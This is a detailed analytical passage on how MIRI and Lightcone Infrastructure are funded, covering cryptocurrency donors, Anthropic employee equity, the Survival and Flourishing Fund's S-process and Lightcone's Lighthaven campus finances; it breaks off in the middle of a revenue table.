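McCaleb had already given MIRI $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP in 2013. The investor's 2017 gift was about twice that size, and MIRI called it its largest donation to date. It was also twice as large as Open Philanthropy's first grant, made in 2016.

MIRI announced the two gifts of May 2021 together and named only Buterin, so they are easy to confuse. Buterin's gift was less than a third the size of the other, from an anonymous investor. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the investor gave tokens that carry votes in MakerDAO, a project that runs a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady price). MIRI sold them for about $5,200 each. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5M of the proceeds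 a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M starting in 2025.

MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) likened this arrangement to a multi-year grant. It was safer than most grants because MIRI already had all the money. The anonymous investor could not end the funding by refusing to renew it, as Good Ventures could with Lightcone in 2024.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI about $4.38M a year. Buterin's gift was worth almost exactly one year of that support, and the annual allowance from the other gift could replace just over half of it. The two gifts probably help explain why MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

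Lightcone's two $1M gifts, from Buterin and McCaleb, were smaller but came when it was in more trouble, after FTX had collapsed and while Open Philanthropy was reducing its support. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka thanks the two men first among the individuals who helped Lightcone survive 2023. Their $2M would have paid for about eight months at Lightcone's reduced budget of $3M a year.

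### How cryptocurrency gains became donations

Habryka traces some of this wealth to LessWrong. Its users took an early interest in cryptocurrency, and he claims that many readers got rich by acting on what they learned there, including by buying cryptocurrency and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

He offers little evidence that the site gives good investment advice. For a year or two he ran a simulated portfolio, following any tip in a LessWrong comment that scored above 40 karma, the site's voting points. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in its December 2025 appeal that the portfolio gained 80% in its first year, half of it from betting against the truck maker Nikola. He then put half the portfolio into options, forgot about them and let them expire, which wiped out most of it. One good year in a simulated portfolio doesn't show that readers in general made money, though some clearly did.

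His account also does not fit the two donors whose names are public, Buterin and McCaleb. They made their money by building cryptocurrency systems, so neither needed a tip from LessWrong. The anonymous investor is more likely to have followed such a tip, but MIRI has described this person only as a cryptocurrency investor and long-time supporter.

US tax law gives people whose assets have risen greatly in value a reason to donate them directly instead of selling them first. Selling a token incurs tax on the gain, but a donor who has held it for more than a year and gives it to a charity generally owes nothing on the gain and can still deduct the full value. If an investor's ether has risen from $10,000 to $1M and the tax rate is 20%, selling first would leave $802,000 to donate, while giving the ether would provide the charity with the whole $1M. Lightcone accepts cryptocurrency and shares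 partly for this reason, and one of its donors recently gave it equity in a private company.

The charity still has to find a buyer, which mattered for Buterin's other gifts in 2021. The creators of a joke currency called SHIB had sent him a huge quantity of it to gain credibility from his name, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. He expected the price to collapse and sold what he could. He also gave tokens nominally worth about $1 billion to an Indian Covid relief fund and $330M to the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing. Most of these were new currencies, and their prices fell steeply once the news spread. MIRI received ether, which has far more buyers, so the $4.4M value of its gift was much more reliable.

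### When prices fall

MIRI avoided most of the price risk on the largest gift by selling the tokens after it received them. But falling prices still affect whether people give. MIRI's largest known cryptocurrency gifts came in 2013, 2017 and 2021, all years when prices rose sharply.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser raised $1.8M from individuals, before matching funds, towards a goal of $6M. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI noted that cryptocurrency markets were down for much of the last quarter of 2025, and that this may have reduced giving from donors who had been generous in boom years.

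The explanation is plausible but hard to test. MIRI had not asked the public for money in six years, and in that time it had turned from technical research to campaigning. Some past donors may have lost touch or preferred the research. MIRI had also been very unsure how much to expect, so missing the goal is weak evidence that any particular group stayed away.

The big gifts come four years apart, which is a problem for a charity that aims to keep two years of spending in reserve. A spending cap helps by making the charity spread a boom-year gift over the lean years that follow. Without a cap, a charity might hire quickly while money seems plentiful and then have to cut staff, as Lightcone did after FTX collapsed.

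FTX is also a reason not to rely on cryptocurrency donors to replace effective altruist ones. Its money came from the same industry, so a crash could reduce both sources of funding at once. However, Buterin and McCaleb gave to Lightcone the year after FTX failed, when cryptocurrency prices were still well below their 2021 peak.

### The donors' ties to effective altruism

Buterin has the best-documented ties to effective altruism. In May 2021 he gave GiveWell about $54M in ether, roughly twelve times his gift to MIRI that month. He has also appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the EA careers service. But he also gives beyond the movement's usual causes. *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a discussion on the EA Forum, lists the Methuselah and Covid gifts and about $2M for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules.

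In *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, Greg Colbourn, a well-known effective altruist, says that effective altruists may have had some influence on Buterin, but he isn't sure they can claim credit. Another commenter there is also unsure how much the contact mattered. Buterin had already given MIRI more than $1M by then, so any persuasion that spring cannot explain why he first supported it.

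It is also unclear whether Buterin would support MIRI's current work. His 2021 gift was for its research programme, and MIRI has since moved into politics. MEXC reports that he has raised concerns about a similar move towards large-scale political action by the Future of Life Institute, another recipient of his SHIB tokens, although he supports some of its recent work. He could have the same reservations about MIRI.

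McCaleb's relationship to EA is harder to determine. He supported MIRI in 2013 and Lightcone ten years later, which suggests a lasting interest in the rationalist organisations. The main public claim about his reasons comes from Habryka, who had a stake in what they were. The anonymous investor's ties to EA are unknown, and MIRI's only hint about them is its mention of the investor's long history of support.

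Other cryptocurrency money was connected to EA, including FTX's grants and Ben Delo's planned share of MIRI's 2020 grant. How donors made their money therefore doesn't reliably show whether they belong to the movement.

Some of Lightcone's other large donors have closer ties to the rationalist community. Scott Alexander gave $100,000 in 2023. Patrick LaVictoire, who left MIRI's research staff in 2017, gave $50,000. A donor known as Drethelin gave $150,000, and Lightcone named the Drethelin Gardens at Lighthaven in return. Donors who give over $20,000 can have their name put on a meeting room or a gazebo. This will appeal to people who are proud of their connection to Lightcone, but Moskovitz wanted almost the opposite from his giving.

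### Whether unconventional work attracted them

In his 2024 argument with Moskovitz, Habryka said that unusual work had attracted Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's announcement, he said that a very substantial part of the money from outside Open Philanthropy was "downstream" of such "weirder" projects. One of his examples was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, and its paper *Eternity in Six Hours*, which considers how a civilisation could spread between galaxies.

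Moskovitz doubted that Open Philanthropy's grants had drawn the three men to MIRI. Tallinn and McCaleb had indeed supported MIRI before those grants began, but the grants could have drawn Buterin. His earliest gift that MIRI has dated came in 2017, after Open Philanthropy's first grant and possibly after its much larger second one.

The anonymous investor's donation is better evidence for Habryka's view. When the investor gave $1.01M in mid-2017, Open Philanthropy had published a mostly negative review of MIRI's research and had not yet announced the grant that followed a favourable review. The investor was therefore probably not just following Open Philanthropy's lead. MIRI's unusual research may have been the attraction, but a personal connection or years of reading Yudkowsky could also explain the donation.

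Buterin's choices fit both Habryka's and Moskovitz's views. Anti-ageing research, new cities and MIRI are the sort of projects that Habryka had in mind. But GiveWell's recommendations, such as malaria prevention, are among the most conventional in effective altruism, and they received far more ether than MIRI did. A donor like Buterin might have been just as happy with a movement that had fewer strange projects, as Moskovitz suspected, and might have funded the strange ones separately.

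### Gifts from AI company employees

Lightcone expected the next large source of individual donations to be the staff of AI companies, especially Anthropic. In December 2025 Habryka put the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public in 2026 at about 35%. Assuming a valuation of around $300 billion, he wrote that it would not surprise him if employees were trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2027. He thought they would manage to give away only about half of this, because there would be too few good projects and new grant programmes would take time to set up.

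Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at five times the valuation he had assumed. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. There is no public sign so far of large gifts from them to Lightcone or MIRI.

Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a $2M goal, only slightly more than the $1.4M that Habryka said Lightcone needed to avoid closing.

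The potential sums are still very large. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share from newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that matching could add $53 billion. The $53 billion figure implies a share price of about $95. At the $83 offering price, the match would be worth about $46 billion, and the shares fell below that price within a week. Gifts of stock in one young company carry much the same risk as gifts of cryptocurrency.

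TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. It is less clear how many of the employees are effective altruists. The Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, published by Dagens PS, cites a *Financial Times* count of more than 60 current and former staff who have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an EA group. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the count is equivalent to roughly 1% of its workforce, though early staff with the most shares could be overrepresented among those who pledged.

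In November 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested equity, after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Some early employees could give millions. Habryka expected OpenAI's staff to be less generous than Anthropic's, and no large gift to Lightcone from this programme is publicly known.

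Both groups might hesitate to give to these charities. Habryka has called Lightcone's stance towards the AI companies "relatively adversarial" and thought this made Lightcone a poor choice to distribute all of their employees' money. MIRI wants governments to halt the work that made the shares valuable. But an employee who shares their worries about AI could see a donation as a way to make up for the risks their own work creates. Such gifts would make both organisations less reliant on Good Ventures, but much of the money would still come from people close to effective altruism.

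## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants allocate money

Jaan Tallinn does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose evaluators, called Recommenders, work out how to divide his money among applicants. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) puts the total at about $150M for more than 300 projects. Buterin, McCaleb and the anonymous investor instead each picked a charity and sent it money.

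MIRI and Lightcone both apply to SFF for money, and two of MIRI's leaders have served as Recommenders.

### From application to shortlist

SFF accepts applications all year through a single form. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), non-profits and individual researchers need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor. Companies can also apply, and may receive an investment instead of a grant.

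The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, which one of SFF's "Speculators" can approve without waiting for the next round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months.

A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the round. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has one. They can add others themselves, but over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

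SFF deducts the early payment from the final award. In 2025 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had a $65,000 Speculation Grant and a final recommendation of $750,000, so it was due another $685,000. If the early payment is larger than the award, the charity keeps it and gets nothing more. This happened to the Center for AI Safety, which had a Speculation Grant of $433,911 when the Recommenders settled on $289,000.

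### Curves, turns and a worked example

For each application they want to support, Recommenders draw a marginal value curve, which shows how much good they expect the next dollar to do given how much the applicant already has. The curve usually slopes downwards, since a charity's first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher, while its tenth $100,000 might only add to its reserves.

SFF's software then simulates the round, so SFF calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The algorithm takes the Recommenders in turn and assigns a portion of money from each according to their curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

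Suppose two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among three charities. The donor trusts them equally, so each has $300,000 to allocate, $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much good each Recommender expects from a charity's first, second and third $100,000, on an arbitrary scale.

| Charity | Ada's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln | 10, 7, 2 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Orchard | 6, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
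| Harbour | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

The simulation runs as follows:

1. Ada gives Kiln its first $100,000, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives Harbour its first, which he values at 9.
3. Ada gives Kiln its second (7), which narrowly beats Orchard's first (6).
4. Ben gives Harbour its second (7).
5. Ada gives Orchard its first (6), because a third for Kiln is worth only 2 to her.
6. Ben gives Harbour its third (3).

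Harbour receives $300,000, Kiln $200,000 and Orchard $100,000. Harbour gets the most even though Ada thinks it is worthless. If Ada and Ben had averaged their values and paid for the six best options, each charity would have received $200,000.

SFF intends this result. It prefers to fund projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Recommenders who object can publicly disendorse a grant, but they can't stop it. In 2025 at least two of them disendorsed a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stayed on the final list.

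Since 2024, SFF has given averages some weight by including a simulated participant, the "synthetic mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone else's. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this participant accounted for $3.58M of the $34.33M recommended that year.

After seeing the simulated grants, the Recommenders meet to argue about them. They choose topics by approval voting, in which people can vote for as many options as they like. They then revise their curves, and the software recalculates the grants. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

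The donor also draws curves for Recommenders, as Recommenders do for charities. Tallinn enters how much he values letting each Recommender allocate another dollar, so the ones he trusts more get more money to allocate. If the donor in the example moved $100,000 from Ben to Ada, Harbour would lose its third $100,000 and Orchard would gain a second $100,000.

Tallinn can then adjust the amounts or make grants that the process did not recommend. In the second half of 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT. Tallinn had already given the group $1M on his own.

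### How much attention an application gets

The method depends on Recommenders being honest and having enough time. For example, Ben could understate how much he likes a popular charity, hoping that Ada will pay for it and leave him more for Harbour. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been a Recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system a little, but that it's obvious when they do. He says SFF is unusually good at shutting out people who try.

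Recommenders' lack of time is a bigger problem. SFF expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications to consider, even after an initial filter, or about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He complained that the procedures made Recommenders look at every application several times without learning much. He had already written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that nobody could seriously investigate all the promising applicants, and that he had relied heavily on heuristics.

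In 2025, SFF recommended an average of $2.9M per Recommender, or about $95,000 for each hour they were expected to work. Recommenders with so little time will probably rely on what they already know about an applicant. This should help MIRI and Lightcone, since most people SFF might invite as Recommenders have read LessWrong or been to Lighthaven.

### Who built it, who pays and how much it has moved

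Lightcone's team developed the software with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company that works with SFF. Habryka says Lightcone worked on it between 2019 and 2024. In 2024 SFC advertised for an engineer to improve and maintain the software, so SFC has probably taken over much of that work. Habryka's best guess is that the system roughly doubled the value of the money that passed through it, and he is more confident that it added at least 20–30%. His team helped build the system, and nobody has tested his estimates.

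Tallinn was the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, joined him in the second half of 2023, but its four grants totaled only $1.55M. Shapira, a Recommender in the 2026 round, traces Tallinn's wealth to Skype, early cryptocurrency holdings and investments in DeepMind and Anthropic, and describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders (*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, 2026).

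The totals below come from SFF's announcement for 2025 and, for earlier rounds, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | Total | SFF's earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $2.01M | $1M–$2M |
| 2020, first half | $1.82M | $0.8M–$1.5M |
| 2020, second half | $3.63M | $2.5M–$3M |
| 2021, first half | $9.76M | $9M–$10M |
| 2021, second half | $9.61M | $8M–$12M |
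| 2022, first half | $8.06M | $5M–$10M |
| 2022, second half | $10M | $8M |
| 2023, first half | $21M | $10M |
| 2023, second half, with Lightspeed Grants | $21.29M | $9M–$21M |
| 2024 | $19.86M | $5M–$15M |
| 2024, hardware safeguards for AI | $4.1M | $1M–$4M |
| 2025 | $34.92M | $10M–$20M |

The twelve rounds total about $146M. Nine exceeded SFF's highest estimate, some only slightly, and none was below the lowest. The real budget is therefore less fixed than Ada and Ben's. The total for the first half of 2023 was more than double the estimate, perhaps because FTX had collapsed a few months earlier and left many of the same charities short of money.

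The 2025 total could still shrink because it includes $9.71M in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the charities raise money elsewhere. If none of them had raised any outside money, the round would have paid out about $25.2M. Each charity chose a matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for every outside dollar, and the algorithm favoured those that accepted a pledge. SFF introduced the pledges partly to make charities more independent and bring in other donors.

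Before its 2026 rounds, SFF estimated that it would allocate $20M to $40M in total. It planned to give out $14M to $28M of this in the main round, with recommendations due in September. The rest was for three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, due by the end of November.

### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023 Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's attempt to bring new donors into the field. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* said the application form should take one or two hours. Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators to read the applications, looking for people who reasoned well in general and knew many of the applicants or their references. Lightcone aimed to decide within 60 days.

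SFF's announcement for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62M in grants that Lightspeed recommended, slightly more than the $9.16M from SFF's own process. Lightspeed's grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, with the largest going to Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group. Many were small and went to people working alone or in tiny groups. Lightspeed also recommended $405,000 for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so its evaluators were willing to fund effective altruism's central organisation.

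The two programmes ran at the same time with different evaluators, and many of the same charities applied to both. Lightspeed therefore set its amounts first, and SFF included them in its own calculation to avoid accidentally overfunding any charity. Some of Lightspeed's money probably replaced grants that SFF would otherwise have made.

Lightspeed seems to have had little success finding new donors in its first year. Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF. SFF's table of grants attributes all the Lightspeed money it lists to him, so any other donors either gave little or paid for grants that aren't in the table.

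Lightcone received nothing from Lightspeed, but was awarded $410,000 through SFF in the same announcement. Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to a programme that his own team ran, because of the conflict of interest. But the team's work on it still needed funding, and Lightcone's funders other than SFF were less interested in grantmaking tools than in its other projects. The programme was meant to make the field less reliant on a few donors, and it ended largely because Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, pulled back.

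### Recusals

Lightcone helped build the software, but SFF's recusal rule limits how much it gains from SFF. Recommenders with a close connection to an applicant may not take part in deciding its grant. Habryka wrote in late 2025 that about half of the Recommenders have typically had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application, because SFF is strict about recusal and tends to invite his team's friends as Recommenders.

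In the example, Harbour would have received nothing if Ben had been forced to recuse himself. An applicant usually needs only one enthusiast, so losing half the Recommenders is a serious disadvantage, especially if they know its work best. But Lightcone's friends are also the most likely to overrate it, so a lower award after recusals isn't necessarily unfair.

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its twelve Recommenders into three tracks. Six are on the Main Track. Three are on the Freedom Track and look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. The other three are on the Fairness Track and look for ways AI could help people with little power. Recommenders on all three tracks can recommend money for any eligible applicant. The 2024 figures are from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

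| Applicant and year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, 2024 | $439,000 | $28,000 | $0 | $47,000 | $513,500 |
| Lightcone, 2025 | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |
| MIRI, 2024 | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |
| MIRI, 2025 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were Main Track Recommenders in 2025. That track supplied only 3% of MIRI's award, which suggests they didn't use their position to help their employer. Mowshowitz sits on CFAR's board and has called Lightcone his top choice for donations. He was on the Freedom Track in both years, yet that track similarly gave Lightcone very little.

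But recusal covers only a Recommender's own connections. Bourgon and Soares still helped decide who else in the field received money, including groups that agree or disagree with MIRI about halting AI development. SFF publishes totals for each track but not for each person, so outsiders can't tell which Recommenders supported giving Lightcone $1,245,000. Lightcone was working with MIRI that year on the website for MIRI's book. If Soares or Bourgon took part in the decision, their connection to Lightcone would be much closer than most grantmakers would accept, but they may well have recused themselves.

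MIRI's award from SFF grew about thirtyfold in a year, from $54,000 to $1.6M. The two Freedom Track Recommenders whose names are public served in both rounds, so new evaluators explain at most part of the increase. The track's total recommendations also rose from $3.29M to $13.99M in 2025, and most of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which the algorithm favoured. MIRI's turn to campaigning may have helped as well. Changes this large would make it hard for a charity to plan around SFF funding.

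### Tallinn's advance to Lightcone

Lightcone also receives less than SFF recommends for it. Tallinn treats much of the $1.7M that settled the FTX claim as an advance on his future donations. He expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone in later rounds, until the amount he withholds reaches $1.29M. This would take $2.58M in recommendations, or about two rounds at the 2025 level.

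Lightcone repays the advance only out of future grants, unlike an ordinary loan. If SFF never recommended Lightcone again, Tallinn would apparently recover nothing more. The arrangement is generous, but it also means other donors have to make up the difference each time SFF recommends a grant.

The halving also weakened Lightcone's matching pledge, cutting the rate SFF had agreed to from 25% to 12.5%. A gift of $1,000 therefore brought Lightcone an extra $125 instead of $250. SFF lists the pledge as $500,000. At the reduced rate, Lightcone would have had to raise $2M from other people to receive $250,000 from Tallinn. Habryka gave the maximum as $325,000, for raising $2.6M. He expected the advance to be nearly paid off if Lightcone met its full target that winter, but the fundraiser fell short.

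### Many evaluators and one main donor

The S-process protects charities from the judgement of any one evaluator. In 2016, three people at Open Philanthropy largely decided how much to give MIRI. At SFF, a charity that eleven Recommenders dislike can still get a large grant if the twelfth thinks highly of it and has enough money to allocate. Most grants are for general support, so charities can decide how to spend them.

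Tallinn also seems less troubled than Moskovitz by what his money pays for. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes Tallinn as recruiting people he respects who see the world very differently, and giving them a lot of freedom. The resulting grants have included campaigns for the legal rights of rivers, longevity research and a pronatalist group. Moskovitz felt responsible for his grantees' opinions and seems very unlikely to delegate on those terms.

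Yet Tallinn influences almost every stage. He or an adviser picks the Speculators, and SFF draws up the list of possible Recommenders with him. He decides how much money each Recommender controls and can change the final amounts. If he lost interest in rationalist organisations, he could exclude them as completely as Good Ventures did, and if he stopped giving, the Recommenders would have nothing to allocate.

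SFF therefore does more for the institutional independence of MIRI and Lightcone than for their financial independence. They can take Tallinn's money without having to please him directly, but they still lose it if he stops giving. They also depend on Anthropic's share price more than is obvious from a list of their funders, because part of Tallinn's fortune is in Anthropic shares. A fall in the price could reduce his giving and that of Anthropic's employees at the same time.

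Adding a wider range of evaluators has not broadened support for MIRI or Lightcone either. The Fairness Track, whose Recommenders have included the AI ethics researchers Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gave them nothing in 2024 or 2025. Nearly all of their money came from the two tracks that included well-known rationalists. The Main Track was not purely rationalist, though, since in 2024 it included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, as well as Scott Alexander.

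In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, another attempt to bring in more donors. The platform is based on the S-process. Any serious donor can join, and no donor can block another's grants. Evaluators don't have to read every application, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant first. Habryka planned to hold a round every three months and expected the first to distribute $15M to $25M, with recommendations due by 22 October.

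Tallinn and Moskovitz were both on the tentative list of large funders for the first round. Two grantmaking funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, planned to put in about $2M each. Lightcone would earn a fee on whatever Moskovitz gave through the platform, though his participation would not be a grant to Lightcone. Lightcone charges 3%, with discounts for the largest donors, and another 2% goes to the evaluators. With four $20M rounds a year, Lightcone would earn up to $2.4M before costs, while it said it needed roughly $2M in donations for 2026.

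Donors who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $2M and would give a project up to $150,000, while another has $1M and would give it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the larger donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the larger donor pays about $117,000 in total. If the larger donor then left, the smaller one could cover the first $100,000, and the project would lose only $50,000. But the smaller donor would have to take about $67,000 from other projects, so this protection works only if the donors who stay have enough money to replace the one who leaves.

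## Whether the Lighthaven campus can pay for Lightcone

Lightcone's only project that earns substantial money is renting out the Lighthaven campus. If the rent could also pay for LessWrong and Lightcone's other work, Lightcone could survive without SFF, cryptocurrency donors or anyone else who might stop giving. In 2025 the campus fell about $400,000 short of covering its own costs. Lightcone's other projects cost another $1.7M, and the campus is very unlikely to earn enough to pay for them too as Lightcone runs it now.

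### The purchase and the lender

Lightcone bought the hotel in November 2022 for $16.5M. A LessWrong user found an "assignment of rents" to an obscure company in Singapore in the Alameda County Recorder's records for the property, and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd and how are they related*. Habryka replied that the company belonged to Jaan Tallinn, who had lent Lightcone $20M through it. In its 2024 complaint, the FTX estate described the same loan and said that Slimrock held a deed of trust on the property.

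A deed of trust works much like a mortgage. If Lightcone stops paying, Slimrock can force a sale of the campus, and the assignment of rents gives it a claim on the income from tenants in the meantime.

According to Protos, Habryka denied that FTX's money paid for the campus. The loan supports his denial, because it covered the whole purchase price and another $3.5M for repairs.

Habryka has said the renovation cost about $6M and, elsewhere, $7M to $8M, but the higher figure includes $1.2M for a building next door. Water and mould damage pushed the cost towards the top of the range he had expected. About $3M came from sources other than the loan, largely SFF and Open Philanthropy, so an effective altruist funder helped pay for the campus before Good Ventures withdrew.

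The interest is $1M a year, or 5% of the loan. The loan is reportedly interest-only, in which case these payments don't reduce the $20M Lightcone owes. Tallinn's terms were probably still better than a bank's. Banks rarely lend more than a property's purchase price, and when Lightcone tried to borrow against the building next door, commercial lenders offered it poor rates. Slimrock also agreed to delay the payment due in November 2024, which Lightcone made in 2025.

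Lightcone therefore paid two years' interest in 2025, or $2M. SFF recommended $1.3M for Lightcone that year, and Tallinn expected to pay only half of it. Lightcone thus paid Tallinn's company more than he gave Lightcone through that round. This is not improper, since he could have earned interest on the $20M elsewhere. But it means that some of what other people donate to Lightcone goes to its most important institutional donor. The debt also gives Tallinn influence that SFF's many evaluators do not reduce, because Lightcone would still owe him the money if he stopped donating.

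When people asked whether the FTX lawsuit endangered the campus, Habryka answered that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity". But a company that Lightcone controls holds the property, so he presumably meant that the debt roughly equaled the property's value. That would leave nothing for FTX's creditors to take.

His own estimates fit that reading. He thought the campus might be worth $20M to a buyer who ran it as an event venue, but only about $15M to one who turned it back into an ordinary hotel. A sale at $20M would repay Slimrock with nothing left over, and a sale at $15M would leave $5M of the debt unpaid. Lightcone therefore couldn't live on the proceeds of selling the campus if donations stopped, although it owns the building next door outright and has valued it at about $1M.

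### The accounts for 2024 and 2025

Habryka originally expected donors to cover a shortfall of about $1M a year, but demand was much higher than he had planned for. The figures below are his, and the 2025 forecast comes from *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which he wrote at the end of 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025, forecast | 2025, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
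| Upkeep, staff, taxes and improvements | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest for the year | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Surplus or loss | –$0.8M | $0 | –$0.4M |

Revenue beat its forecast by $600,000 in 2025, but running costs exceeded theirs by $1M. Habryka had expected these costs to stay flat while revenue grew, because he saw a lot of waste in the upkeep and thought some 2024 expenses would not recur. Instead, costs rose by about 70 cents for every extra dollar the campus brought in between 2024 and 2025.

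Around $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. In December 2025, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had applied for an exemption a little over a year earlier, and that he expected the county to take two or three years to decide. If the county grants the exemption, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while the application was pending. With the exemption, the campus would have lost about $100,000 in 2025, which Habryka counts as basically breaking even.

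That year, donors paid for the campus's $400,000 loss, the $1M of late interest for 2024, and $1.7M for everything else Lightcone did. This came to $3.1M, almost exactly what Lightcone raised.

Most of the $1.7M paid the salaries of a small core team whose members move between projects. In late 2024 Habryka guessed that the team would spend about 65% of its work in the coming year on LessWrong, which cost more than $1M a year to run. When some readers said the website should cost far less, he answered that the original LessWrong had moderators, working servers and people to fix bugs, but declined quickly without further development, partly because it missed the shift to mobile phones. He thought the current site would die slowly within three or four years if his team worked on it much less.

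Advertising would hardly help. LessWrong had about 20 million page views a year when he did the calculation, and at $2 per thousand views it would have earned $40,000. Lightcone's other sources of income are also small:

- LessOnline, its yearly conference for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025.
- Inkhaven, a month-long residency where 41 writers each published a post every day, lost about $50,000, mainly because Lightcone could have rented the campus to someone else.
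- The website for *AI 2027* brought in about $100,000, which was less than Lightcone paid its staff for the time they spent on it.

That leaves the campus as the only existing project with enough revenue to make a real difference to the budget.

### What Lightcone charges

Lightcone could make more money from Lighthaven if it tried. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, it offered large discounts, and sometimes free use, to groups whose work it thought would make the world better. It warned that it might charge more than the listed price if a client's best alternative was much more expensive. It did not expect to make much profit.

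For many organisations it already knew, Lightcone set the price of an event halfway between the most the client said it would pay and Lightcone's marginal cost, which is the extra expense of hosting that event. The client's maximum was the price at which it would be just as happy with its next best venue.

If a charity would pay up to $60,000 for a weekend conference that costs Lightcone an extra $30,000 to host, the price is the midpoint, $45,000, and each side is $15,000 better off than without the booking. The charity could save $5,000 by claiming its maximum was $50,000, so the rule works best among people who trust each other.

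Marginal cost excludes interest and any other expense Lightcone would have if the campus stood empty. A booking at this price always helps pay those expenses, but a full calendar of such bookings might not cover them.

Habryka reported that clients on average valued their events at about twice what they cost Lightcone to host. The average price is then one and a half times the marginal cost, leaving a third of each payment for fixed costs. He used the same ratio to argue that Lighthaven was worth donating to. If revenue was $3.1M, clients were getting about $4.1M of value from the campus, more than it cost to run, so a donor who already wanted to support the clients should be glad to support the venue. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks that some of the clients' events do little good.

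### How much revenue would be enough

At 2025 costs, the campus and Lightcone's other projects together needed $5.3M ($3.6M plus $1.7M). If Lighthaven had earned that much with no increase in its costs, Lightcone would not have needed donations for its regular work. The $5.3M is $2.1M, or about two-thirds, more than the campus earned.

Lightcone would need more than $2.1M in extra bookings to close a gap of $2.1M, because more events mean more cleaning, staff and repairs. If only a third of each extra dollar is left after these costs, it would need another $6.3M in bookings. That would bring total revenue to about $9.5M, three times the figure for 2025, which was already the venue's busiest year.

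Raising prices would be easier, since it costs nothing to host the same event at a higher price. One reader suggested that Lightcone charge its regular clients close to the most they would pay, because they would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt. The next table shows the estimated effects this and other changes would have had in 2025. The estimates apply Habryka's average ratio to all revenue and assume that no client would have left.

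| Change | Campus surplus or loss | Left for donors to cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | –$0.4M | $2.1M |
| No property tax | –$0.1M | $1.8M |
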